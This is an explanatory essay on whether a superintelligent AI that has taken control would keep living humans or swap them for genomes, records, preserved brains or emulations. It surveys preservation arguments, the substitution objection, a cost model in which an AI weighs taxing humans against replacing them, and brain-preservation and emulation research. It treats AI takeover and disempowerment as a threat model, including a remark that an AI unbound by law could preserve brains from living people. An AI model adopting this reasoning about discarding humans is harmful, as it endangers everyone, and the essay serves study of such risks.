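# Whether brain scans, archives and simulations could take the place of living humans

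## What is the case for saying that archives could replace living humans?

Some researchers expect that AI systems will one day be more capable than humanity as a whole and will have the power to decide its fate. Such a system, or a group of them, is a *successor*. Discussions of what a successor would do usually start by distinguishing final goals from instrumental ones. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. For example, someone who wants to live by the sea may first want money. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes instrumental goals as those that help with almost any other goal. Its main example is staying in existence, and others are controlling and understanding one's surroundings. The usual conclusion is that a successor would be dangerous to humans, because it will want resources whatever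 its final goal is, and humans occupy a planet full of them.

*Preservation arguments* use the same logic to reach the opposite conclusion. The writer picks something a successor would need whatever its goals, claims that living humans supply it, and infers that the successor would have an *instrumental reason* to keep them alive, even if it cared nothing for them.

Writers differ on what humans supply. The online essay *AI Needs Us?* argues that human societies are too complex for any model to predict in full, so an AI that wants to learn must keep observing the original. *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* (2026), a personal blog post, argues that humans' independent judgement is a check that helps an advanced system find the limits of what it knows. Humans might also be able to put things right if the machines failed in some way they had not foreseen. The argument from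 trust is that an AI that spares a weaker party gives other powerful agents some evidence that it will deal fairly with them. The argument from trade is that somebody else, perhaps a distant civilisation, might pay for access to humans. The argument from labour is simply that people make things and do work. In *Living with AGI* (2025), even the pseudonymous essayist funnyfranco, who thinks extinction far likelier, allows one realistic scenario for survival, in which humans serve as caretakers.

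### Musk's claim and the efficiency reply

The best-known preservation argument came from Elon Musk in July 2023, when he was launching xAI, his AI company. He said in a live audio discussion on Twitter that the safest AI would probably be a maximally curious and truthful one, because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity. He meant this as a safety plan, and preferred it to programming morality into an AI because that raises the question of whose morality to use (longer transcript quoted in Scott Alexander, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

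One difficulty with the plan is that nobody may know how to give an AI curiosity, or any other exact desire. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on the danger from advanced AI, make this point in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" when it was under instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Even if xAI succeeded, Musk's comparison would be odd, because it compares living humans only with bare rock. The AI could instead keep a file of everything known about humans, or build something more interesting than humans out of the same atoms. The *substitution objection* is that some alternative like these would serve the same purpose as living people while using fewer resources.

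Soares and Yudkowsky give the objection its most general form in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider an AI that values symmetry. They chose this example because "symmetry" is a less warm word than "truth" or "beauty" and so is easier to think about clearly. The atoms in a human body could be rearranged into something far more symmetrical, and the matter of a civilisation could be made into factories that produce symmetrical objects better than ours do. This counters the argument that such an AI would cherish humans because they are bilaterally symmetrical and make many car wheels.

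Suppose next that the AI has some peculiar notion of symmetry on which humans rank very high. The people now alive are still not the most symmetrical possible people, and the AI could clone the best specimen or breed better ones. It could also keep them using fewer resources than it would take to let them wander about. Soares and Yudkowsky compare this to how humans treat farm animals. Hens are still humanity's best way of making eggs, and the result has been factory farms, along with meat birds whose breasts grow so large that they cannot walk. Several companies are now trying to make beef without the cow. A preference for eggs or beef gives no one a reason to treat the animal well, or to keep it at all once something else yields the same product for less.

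An AI with a use for humans might get the same use from something else, and then it would not need to keep humans alive for that purpose. If it could not, it would keep them in whatever condition served that use, even if no one would want to live that way.

Soares and Yudkowsky argue that, among all the arrangements of matter a very capable engineer could make, it would be a remarkable coincidence if present-day humans were the best at anything in particular. This does not prove that a better alternative exists for every purpose. The argument seems right for an agent that pursues one goal as far as it can, but it is less clear for other kinds of agent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the picture of a successor as a single-goal optimiser and argues that intelligence depends on many partly conflicting values, which keep one another from producing extreme solutions. An agent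 of that sort might keep plenty of things that are not the best at anything. Still, having many values only removes the pressure towards the extreme. For living humans to benefit, at least one of those values would have to favour them over the alternatives.

### Copies and better tools

A living human can be replaced by a copy, which holds the same information, or by a better tool, which does the same job without holding any information about the person. Genomes, recordings and brain scans are copies, while the symmetrical object is a better tool. Astral Codex Ten's prediction that a curious AI would scan all humans and run simulations from the scans is about copies.

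A commenter replying to *AI Needs Us?* argued that, for any purpose that does not refer to humanity or the past, a superintelligence could make something that serves the purpose better than whatever already exists. If a successor wants to know how humans came to build it, an invented creature won't help, but a copy of a human might. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Soares and Yudkowsky likewise argue that an AI that cared about its own history could preserve human brains in amber, or record in a digital file how our atoms used to be arranged.

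The two kinds of substitute also fail for different reasons. A copy fails if it leaves out something the purpose requires, whereas a better tool fails if the purpose was about humans themselves. Whether a copy leaves out something necessary is largely a question for neuroscience and biology.

### Labour

The labour reason is the clearest case for better tools, because the value of work lies in its product, and zinc is equally useful whoever smelts it. The most careful recent defence of this reason, *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* by the economist Thompson (2025), also uses zinc as its example. Thompson considers an AI that gives human welfare no weight and whose goal is to make paperclips, which require zinc that humans own. In the case that matters here, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, it has no rivals, and humans have nowhere to flee.

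Each period the AI can trade, steal or tax. Trading always pays less than taxing, so the choice lies between the other two. If it steals, it gains a large amount *S* once and then a small amount *s* in every later period, because people who have lost everything stop producing much. If it taxes, it gains a middling amount *T* every period. Let δ be its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values next period's income relative to this period's. It will tax when

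δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

that is, when the output it would lose later, suitably discounted, is worth at least the extra it could grab now. Say that stealing yields 100 at once and 5 a year afterwards, and that taxing yields 40 a year. Then the AI taxes if δ is at least 60/95, or about 0.63. Thompson thinks a real AI would clear a bar like that easily, since a digital mind can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, and so nearly all of its existence lies ahead of it. It would behave like a rational autocrat, taking some of what humans make and leaving enough to keep them at work.

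There is no option in the model to replace the humans. Add one. Let the AI put its own machines on the same ground, at a one-off cost *K*, and earn *R* a year from them. Taxing humans now beats replacing them only if

*K* ≥ (*R* − *T*) / (1 − δ)

With *T* at 40, *R* at 50 and δ at 0.99, the AI would prefer to keep the humans only if the changeover cost more than 1,000, or twenty-five years' worth of tax. That threshold grows without limit as δ approaches 1. A more patient AI has less reason to steal from humans, but more reason to replace them once machines are even slightly more profitable. Machines probably would be more profitable in the end, because *T* is only what remains after people have fed and housed themselves and kept enough to make the work worthwhile. Thompson's other safeguard, the threat to stop producing unless the AI pays in advance, also weakens, because an AI that can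 get its zinc elsewhere would lose little from a strike.

Thompson uses David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage to explain why an AI that is better at everything would still want human zinc. The AI's computing power might be worth so much more in designing starships that it would gain by leaving the smelting to humans. Yudkowsky objects to this use of Ricardo in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. His example is trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault would have to get more than $77 of enjoyment from the cookie and also be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. Ricardo's principle shows that two existing parties can both gain by trading, but it does not guarantee that the stronger party will not take the weaker one's land and install a more productive neighbour.

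The labour reason would therefore hold only for a limited time. As the research group AI Impacts observes in *We don't trade with ants*, AI could become very powerful some time before it can do everything humans do, and people might keep some niche uses in the meantime. Chess suggests how this period might end. A human working with a chess program plays better than a human alone, but according to Soares and Yudkowsky, in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, the pair now plays worse than the program by itself. Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI would not rely on human inputs at all, and hopes that in that case humanity could bribe it to limit the incidental damage it does.

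### The test

It follows that nobody can establish a preservation argument merely by showing that humans are useful, and nobody can refute one merely by pointing to a substitute. What counts is the comparison. A reason supports keeping living humans only if

value of living humans − value of the best substitute > cost of living humans − cost of the best substitute

where the successor's own goals fix the value. The costs include whatever the successor gives up. In a challenge that the economist Caplan (2016) reprinted in order to answer it, Yudkowsky put this in terms of a machine that wants only paperclips: it does not hate you, but you consist of atoms it could use, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. One feature of the test works in humanity's favour. A single living population could serve several purposes at once, and the successor would bear its cost only once, whereas it might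 need a separate substitute for each purpose.

Farmers face a similar choice when a breed of cattle becomes rare. They can keep a herd, or freeze embryos and rebuild the herd if they ever need it. Gandini et al. (2007), in *The costs of breed reconstruction from cryopreserved material in mammalian livestock species*, calculated that 430 embryos, divided between two sites for safety, give a 90% chance of recovering 25 females of breeding age, with about as many males. At their prices of 100 euros per cattle embryo and 0.3 euro per embryo per year for storage, the bank costs 43,000 euros to set up and 129 euros a year to maintain. Rebuilding would take about two years, nine months for the pregnancy and fifteen for the calves to mature.

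*Cow-calf production cost trends* (Euken, 2025) gives the US Department of Agriculture's 2024 estimate for live cows in the northern Great Plains as $950 per cow in yearly operating costs and another $900 in fixed costs. At that rate, 25 cows cost about $46,000 a year, not including feed for a bull. The two sets of prices are about seventeen years apart and come from opposite sides of an ocean, but those differences are too small to explain a gap of several hundredfold.

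Whether a farmer is better off with a living herd or frozen genetic material depends on what the farmer wants the breed for. *Confirming the decision to cryoconserve*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), rates the options by purpose. Frozen material scores higher than a herd on the farm as a safeguard against disease and disaster, but it scores nothing for letting the breed go on adapting or for keeping up the rural culture around it. If the farmer wants only the safeguard, freezing is the better choice, because the herd costs more and adds no value. If the herd also produces calves that sell for more than its upkeep, it has no extra cost, and even a slight advantage over frozen material is enough to justify keeping it. The FAO guidelines treat a gene bank in most cases as a complement to living animals, not a replacement. A gene bank also depends on living cattle, since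 a frozen embryo needs a cow to carry it, and the bank is cheap partly because someone else keeps those cattle.

### The range of substitutes

The copies of humans that would take the fewest resources to keep are genomes, which contain the instructions for building a body but nothing that its owner learned. Stored cells and embryos come next, followed by records of what people said and did, such as writing, film and messages. A preserved brain would keep at least some of the physical structure that holds a person's memories. A *brain scan* is a digital record of that structure, in principle detailed enough to build a working model from. One part of it would be a *connectome*, the map of all a brain's neurons and the connections between them. All of these are *archives*, meaning that nothing in them is running, and a successor that wanted living or running humans again would have to achieve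 a *revival*.

Other substitutes do run. A *simulation* reproduces what people do, without necessarily reproducing how their brains do it. An *emulation* reproduces a brain's behaviour by copying its internal workings at some chosen level of detail. Both use energy for as long as they run, so they lose some of the cheapness that makes a freezer or a hard disk attractive. The substitutes are also hard to rank, because an embryo could grow into a living person, which no film can do, while a library holds a great deal that no single brain ever contained.

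### A successor that cares about people

Every version of the objection assumes that humans are valued for some further purpose, which a substitute could serve instead. If a successor values people going on living their lives, a freezer full of genomes provides none of what it values, and neither does a better smelter. Soares and Yudkowsky accept this. They conclude in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* that an AI would have to care about us at least a little to keep us alive and well.

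Keeping humans alive would still take resources, and opinions differ on how much an AI would have to care about humans to spend them. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that even a slight regard for human welfare might be enough, since humans would use some of the AIs' matter and computing power but would not slow their technical progress. Yudkowsky is less hopeful that an AI would give up even a small share of its resources. He compares an AI that had captured the Sun's whole output to Arnault, who has $170 billion. Earth's sunlight would be roughly as small a share of that output as $77 is of Arnault's fortune, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who might like it. But this shows only that people don't give money away just because the amount is small, which is little evidence about an AI that cares even slightly about human welfare.

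The AI would also have to value living humans in particular. If it instead valued human minds, human history or the human genome for their own sake, a good enough copy might preserve everything it valued.

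## What would genomes, records and preserved brains keep, and what would they lose?

### Genomes and frozen cells

A human genome is a sequence of about 3.1 billion bases, the chemical units of DNA. Each base is one of four kinds and takes two bits to store, so the sequence takes 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes. Everybody has two versions, one from each parent, so storing both takes twice as much.

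Each additional genome takes much less space to store, because people share nearly all of their DNA. A typical person differs from the standard reference genome at four to five million places. These are about 700 bases apart on average, so a file can record the distance from each one to the next in about 11 bits and the difference itself in another two or three. At that rate, 4.5 million differences take between 7 and 8 megabytes. In 2009 Scott Christley and colleagues compressed the genome of James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, to about 4 megabytes, partly by referring to a catalogue of common variants. If every genome could be compressed that far, those of all eight billion people now alive would fit on 1,600 hard disks of 20 terabytes each.

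Genetic data can be stored in materials that outlast hard disks. In 2024 researchers at the University of Southampton used a laser to write a full human genome into a small crystal of fused quartz, which the university expects to hold the data for billions of years. The crystal went to an archive in an Austrian salt mine, with a pictorial key to help a finder understand what DNA is and where in a cell it belongs. Peter Kazansky, who led the work, hoped the crystal might one day serve as a blueprint for bringing humanity back, but accepted that nobody can yet make a human from genetic information alone. He pointed to a bacterium with a synthetic genome that Craig Venter's team made in 2010. Its genome was nearly 3,000 times shorter than ours, and the team still had to put it into a living cell of a related species to get it working.

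A human genome needs an egg cell for the same reason. The egg contains the machinery that reads DNA, along with mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy and have a small genome of their own. The embryo then needs a womb. In 2017 doctors in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in bags of fluid for up to four weeks, but ewes had already carried them for most of the pregnancy. After birth a baby gets its gut microbes from its mother and other people, and it needs years of care. A frozen embryo also needs a womb and care, but it already has the cell machinery and can last for decades. In July 2025 a woman in the United States gave birth from an embryo frozen in 1994.

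A capable successor might manage to build the egg, womb and nursery, but it could not recover the upbringing, language or memories of the people whose genomes it held. Children can make up for a little of this themselves. When Nicaragua opened large schools for deaf children around 1980, the pupils had no common sign language, so they created one, and younger pupils made it more elaborate. People grown from genomes would probably develop a language too, but without records to learn from, they would not speak any earlier one.

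### Records

Records contain much of what genomes leave out. *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation*, an essay from the Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit that promotes research on storing brains, presents speech, writing and recording as early steps in moving the contents of minds into longer-lasting things. A mathematical proof, a statute or a novel loses nothing when its author dies, provided someone can still read it.

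For some purposes a record is better than the living person. Deb Roy, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fitted his house with cameras and microphones to study how his son learned to talk. He collected about 90,000 hours of video and 140,000 hours of sound during the boy's first three years. Roy could trace a word from the first times the boy heard it to the first time the boy said it, which no one in the family could have done from memory. Medical tests and sensors also pick up facts that people could not report about themselves. But people measure only what they have thought to ask about, and they mostly write down what they expect others not to know already.

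Some knowledge never gets written down because the people who have it cannot put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded by relying on published descriptions alone. The ones that got a laser to work had been in touch with people who had already built one. Reading a text also takes knowledge that the text may not contain. No one can read Linear A, a script of Bronze Age Crete, although clay tablets written in it have lasted about 3,500 years.

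A very capable successor could infer a lot that nobody wrote down, and might have worked out the laser from first principles. It would have more trouble reconstructing an individual, because many different minds could have written the same letters and behaved the same way on film. Those minds would differ in what they kept to themselves and in what they would have done in situations that never came up. To revive a person from records alone, a successor would have to choose one of them, and it could not use the archive to check whether it had chosen correctly.

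### How to preserve a brain

A preserved brain might contain what its owner remembered but never told anyone. But a brain begins to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply, and ordinary freezing damages it with ice crystals. *Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation* tackles both problems. Aurelia Song, who devised the method and co-founded the company Nectome to develop it, describes its origins in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. Neuroscientists could already fix a brain almost instantly with chemicals, but couldn't preserve it for a century. Cryonics organisations, which store the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, could keep a brain cold indefinitely but damaged it while preparing it. Song combined the neuroscientists' chemical fixation with the cryonicists' cold storage.

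The operator first pumps glutaraldehyde through the arteries that supply the brain. This fixative bonds the brain's proteins to one another, which halts its chemistry. The operator then adds a cryoprotectant, which works like antifreeze. It has to go in slowly, because a fast dose draws water out of the tissue and shrinks it. The fixative allows time for this by keeping the tissue from decaying. Finally, the operator cools the brain to about −135 °C, where it turns solid like glass without forming ice.

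The Brain Preservation Foundation had offered a prize for preserving a whole mammal brain with its connections intact. Its president, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, spent three days watching Song preserve, cool and rewarm a rabbit brain and a pig brain. He sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers when he was not watching them, and he did the cutting and electron microscopy himself. His images resolved details of 8 to 16 nanometres, while a synapse, the junction between two neurons, is about 100 nanometres across. He and another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, could trace neurons through the images and judged that both brains passed. They examined samples from randomly chosen regions because no one was close to being able to image an entire brain. The rabbit brain spent only one night in cold storage, according to the foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain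 Evaluation Images*, so the expectation that such a brain would last for centuries is based on the chemistry of cold tissue, not on a long trial.

The method used on the rabbit brain rules out biological revival, although Newsweek reported that the result improved the prospects of bringing frozen human brains back to life. The fixative bonds the proteins irreversibly, so the brain can never work again, as the foundation explained in *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* when it announced the pig prize. The brain could be revived only by scanning its structure and building an emulation from the scan. The foundation also declined to support offering the method to patients on the strength of one laboratory demonstration.

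Both prize-winning procedures began on a living, anaesthetised animal. The law does not allow this with people, so Song spent nine years adapting the method to start after death. From experiments on rats, she concluded that it must start within twelve minutes of the heart stopping, with a blood thinner given beforehand. Future Timeline (2026), reporting on her team's preprint about pigs, puts the limit at about 14 minutes and describes intact synapses in the brains that met it. In Song's best human case, she began about 90 minutes after a 46-year-old man had died. Some regions of his brain never received the chemicals, and Hayworth did not think even the better regions were traceable. Song reports the same of every other human brain she has preserved after any appreciable delay.

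There are several hundred preserved people and many thousands of brains in research banks, but most are probably poor records of anyone's memories. This would be less of a problem for a successor willing to break the law, because it could start with people who were still alive, as Song did with her rabbits, and so avoid the time limit that applies after death.

Storing preserved brains would not cost much either. *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure in which a fixed brain soaks in cryoprotectant and then goes into a freezer at −20 °C. CT scans of three human brains indicated that the liquid takes about nine months to spread throughout the brain. The team checked for damage by examining small samples from two dog brains under a microscope. The first set went into the freezer too soon and ice formed in the white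 matter, but a slower schedule preserved the fine structure. After soaking, the only running cost is that of an ordinary freezer.

Some researchers leave out the fixative to keep biological revival possible, but their results are more modest. *Scientists Successfully Freeze and Rewarm Mouse Brain Slices* describes slices of mouse brain that, after being stored in a glassy state, could again strengthen their synapses as they do in learning. This is evidence that the tissue could form new memories, but little evidence that it kept old ones. Whole brains are harder to preserve this way because the cryoprotectant has to get in and out through the blood vessels. *Honey I Shrunk the Brain*, a critique of a 2026 preprint on this approach, notes that some neurons burst when the cryoprotectant was removed too fast, and that the preprint reports a remedy without presenting the data. The preprint's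 human evidence comes from one 73-year-old man whose brain was seriously damaged before preservation began.

### Whether the memories would still be there

Preserving a brain's structure keeps its memories only if they are stored in that structure. There is good evidence that long-term memories do not need continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of the field, points out that in some heart operations surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake up with their memories and personality largely unaffected. Short-term memories probably depend on activity that preservation stops, so even a perfectly preserved person would lose memories of the last stretch of life.

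In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked neuroscientists how much a preserved brain would retain. They invited two groups between August and October 2024. The first was researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory, and 33 of the 273 with working addresses replied. The second was drawn from the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference, and 279 of 3,830 replied. Of these 312 people, 230 finished the survey.

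For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that an animal's brain would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories" after ideal aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. The median answer was 41%. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the field is divided and the median is not typical of either cluster. The memory researchers' median was lower than the conference group's, 30% against 50%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

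"At least some" is also an easy standard to meet. The survey's examples of a memory included a password and a route through a maze, so a brain that retained only one of those would count as a success. Respondents also judged how likely it was that one could in theory use an animal's preserved brain, along with recordings of activity from other members of its species, to build an emulation that accurately reproduced its long-term memory behaviour. The median was 40%, almost the same as for the easier question. Since the emulation needs far more information, many respondents may have been expressing a general attitude to the idea more than estimating each task separately. The median rose to 62% when they were told to suppose that there were also recordings from the animal's own brain cells. A successor could make such recordings while people were alive and preserve their brains afterwards,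 which would produce a better archive than starting at death.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also found that about 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. But there was no consensus on how detailed a scan would have to be, and a majority thought it would need to capture the types and positions of individual molecules in at least some cases. When asked what a reader might need besides a static snapshot, 46.5% chose recordings of changing brain activity. If they are right, even a perfectly preserved brain might be unreadable without such recordings. The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125, though that date is a poor guide to how long a successor would take.

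The same three researchers asked doctors a different question. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 334 physicians in the United States (150 in primary care and 184 in other specialties), conducted through Sermo, an online platform for verified medical professionals. The physicians imagined a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose brain scans and biopsies showed intact structure down to the synapses. They estimated the probability that "a significant amount of the neurally-encoded information" behind memory and personality remained, so that revival might be technologically possible even in the distant future. The median estimate was 25.5%. In answer to a separate question about how plausible revival was, 27.9% found it somewhat or very plausible and 47% somewhat or very implausible.

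The 25% is the estimated chance that enough information would remain for revival to be possible, assuming preservation had gone almost perfectly. People sometimes quote it as the chance that a preserved patient will live again. To get that chance, one would have to multiply the 25% by the chance of preservation going that well and by the chance that somebody later develops the technology and uses it. There are also reasons to treat both surveys with some caution. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the subject, and doctors are not generally experts on memory. The invitation to the doctors mentioned preservation after death, which may have attracted people who already had views about it. The neuroscientists knew beforehand only that their survey was about memory.

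A better test would be to read a memory out of a preserved brain, and no one has done this. A $100,000 prize is offered to the first person to decode a non-trivial memory, or some other learned function, from a static map of a brain's synapses. It was still unclaimed in December 2025, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), and the organisers were still discussing what should count as non-trivial. The closest result so far comes from a worm, *C. elegans*, which can remember a learned response after being frozen and revived. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, whose authors include one of the scientists behind that experiment, acknowledges that no independent group has repeated it, and that the worm has about 300 neurons to a human's 86 billion. The experimenters also recovered the memory by reviving the worm, whereas a memory in a fixed human brain would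 have to be read from the brain's structure.

### Captive animals and stored seeds

Conservationists have more experience than anyone at removing a population from its way of life and trying to return it. The Hawaiian crow, or ʻalalā, disappeared from the wild in 2002 and survives in breeding centres. Ann Tanimoto and colleagues compared the calls of captive birds with recordings of wild ones from the 1990s. The captive birds had about as many kinds of call but gave fewer alarm calls, and they did not give the loud calls that wild crows had used to claim territory. Between 2016 and 2019 conservationists released about thirty crows on the island of Hawaiʻi. Three of the first five soon died. Later groups were first trained to recognise the native hawk, but hawks still killed some of them, and in 2020 the project brought the last five survivors back into captivity. A new attempt began in 2024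 on Maui, where that hawk does not live.

It is hard to say how much the lost calls contributed, since storms and hunger also killed some of the birds. More broadly, Donal Smith and colleagues counted nearly a hundred species that had died out in the wild since 1950 while surviving in zoos, gardens or seed banks. People had returned twelve to the wild, eleven had gone extinct altogether, and most of the others still depended on human care.

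Frozen cells can preserve genes that the living population has lost, but they do not preserve what animals learn from one another. In 2020 a domestic mare gave birth to Kurt, a Przewalski's horse cloned from cells that San Diego Zoo had frozen in 1980. Kurt had grown up without others of his kind, so his keepers put him with a young Przewalski's mare to learn how such horses behave, which they could do only because other Przewalski's horses were still alive.

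Seeds do much better because each contains an embryo and its first food, and a wheat plant doesn't need to learn anything from other wheat. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Arctic Norway stores duplicates from seed banks around the world. When the war in Syria cut researchers off from their bank near Aleppo, they withdrew about 38,000 samples from Svalbard in 2015, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seed back to the vault. The recovery still depended on people who knew how to grow the seeds.

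Humans resemble the crow more than the wheat, but the comparison is imperfect. The crows' calls changed over generations in aviaries, whereas a frozen embryo or a recording would stay the same. Conservationists also needed birds that could survive among hawks without help, while a successor could remove the dangers to revived humans. Most importantly, humans, unlike crows, leave books, which a successor could teach revived children to read. Those children would still be learning to be human from nonhuman teachers, unless the successor had kept some living people to raise them.

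## How well can emulations and simulated people stand in for real ones?

An archive can't respond to anything until someone revives it, so a successor that wanted to see how people respond to something new would need a running emulation or simulation. Following a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes and a simulation as one that reproduces only its outputs.

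A language model trained on someone's diary, for example, is a simulation. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a plausible answer, whereas a true emulation would either recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum standard for a brain emulation. It must include nearly all of the brain's neurons (90% in one version of the report, 95% in another) and follow an accurate connectome down to individual synapses. It must distinguish between types of cell, treat each neuron as at least a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires, and run on the timescale of those firings, which is thousandths of a second. A model can meet this standard and still be a poor likeness of the brain. It could also qualify without being able to form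 new memories, because the standard doesn't require learning.

### Mapping and recording a brain

To build an emulation, researchers must map the brain's structure, record its activity, work out how each part behaves, and run the resulting model. Mapping destroys the brain, so researchers who want both kinds of data from one individual must record the activity first.

To map a brain's wiring, or connectome, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 15 years and cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices. Recent projects on zebrafish larvae have cut this to roughly $100 per neuron. Researchers now have complete connectomes for the worm and the adult fruit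 fly, but only fragments for mammals. The largest human fragment is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers have fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons.

At $100 per neuron, mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion of a human would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report, sets budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. Meeting those budgets would require the cost per neuron to fall to about $14 for the mouse and $1.16 for the human. The summary projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, but this projection is based on three mapping projects in forty years and some expert estimates of present costs.

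Most of the cost of mapping a mouse brain comes from proofreading, which means correcting the software's errors. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. Proofreaders need around 40 hours for one of the most difficult mouse neurons. A recent preprint reports software that speeds up proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images. If that holds up on other data, mapping a mouse brain for $1 billion looks much more realistic.

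Scanning a human brain would still be an enormous job. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging one in the same time would take 48,000 microscopes. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in the whole world in 2025. A map of the wiring would take up much less space. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes 100 bits for each of a brain's 170 trillion synapses, which comes to about 2 petabytes, or a hundred 20-terabyte hard disks per person.

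Recording brain activity is further behind. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half the neurons in the worm. These recordings last minutes or hours and usually capture one to thirty frames a second, which is too slow to catch every firing. In humans, researchers can record single neurons only during medical treatment and in tiny regions. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* notes that recordings now capture about 100 times more neurons than 25 years ago. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording out of reach in mammals for the foreseeable future.

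### From data to a running model

A modeller then has to decide how each neuron turns input into output. In the simplest common model, a neuron's voltage rises with each incoming signal and leaks away between signals, and the neuron fires when its voltage passes a threshold. More elaborate models include the channels in the cell's membrane and the shape of its branches. All these models need numbers that a wiring diagram does not include, such as the threshold and the strength of each synapse. Recordings help researchers estimate these numbers, but different values can produce the same recorded activity. To choose between them, researchers have to interfere with the brain, for instance by activating one neuron with light and watching which others respond.

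A scan of the tissue may reveal some of the missing numbers. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that larger ones were reliably stronger. If many properties can be inferred from visible structure in this way, a sufficiently detailed scan could replace much of the recording of brain activity. That would matter most for people who died before anyone recorded theirs.

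Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation has to include, so estimates of the computing it needs vary widely. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues, assuming fairly simple neurons, estimated about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. By their figures, xAI's Colossus cluster of 100,000 chips could in theory do ten times that many operations per second. In 2024 a team ran a model the size of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, but it could not have used a real person's wiring because no human connectome exists. The simple models behind these estimates also leave out long-term learning.

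On present hardware, an emulated American would use at least several hundred times as much energy as a living one. A tenth of Colossus is 10,000 chips, which would draw 7 megawatts at 700 watts each. A human body needs about 100 watts, and the average American accounts for less than 10 kilowatts even when all energy use is counted, including heating, transport and industry. This gap may not last, because a biological brain runs on about 20 watts and there is no obvious reason a machine could not eventually come close to that.

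*State of Brain Emulation 2025* concludes that the main barrier to brain emulation is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. It suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could be built within the decade for a few hundred million dollars.

### The worm and the fly

Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 300 or so neurons of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but nobody has yet produced an emulation that behaves like the worm across its normal range of activities. OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, has a model that can crawl but does not yet follow smells, seek a preferred temperature or learn. One reason is that scientists had measured only a few of the ion channels that govern how the worm's neurons respond, so the modellers had to borrow values from other species.

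The wiring diagram also omits signals that travel outside synapses. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. These chemicals include neuropeptides, of which the worm makes more than 300. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes them.

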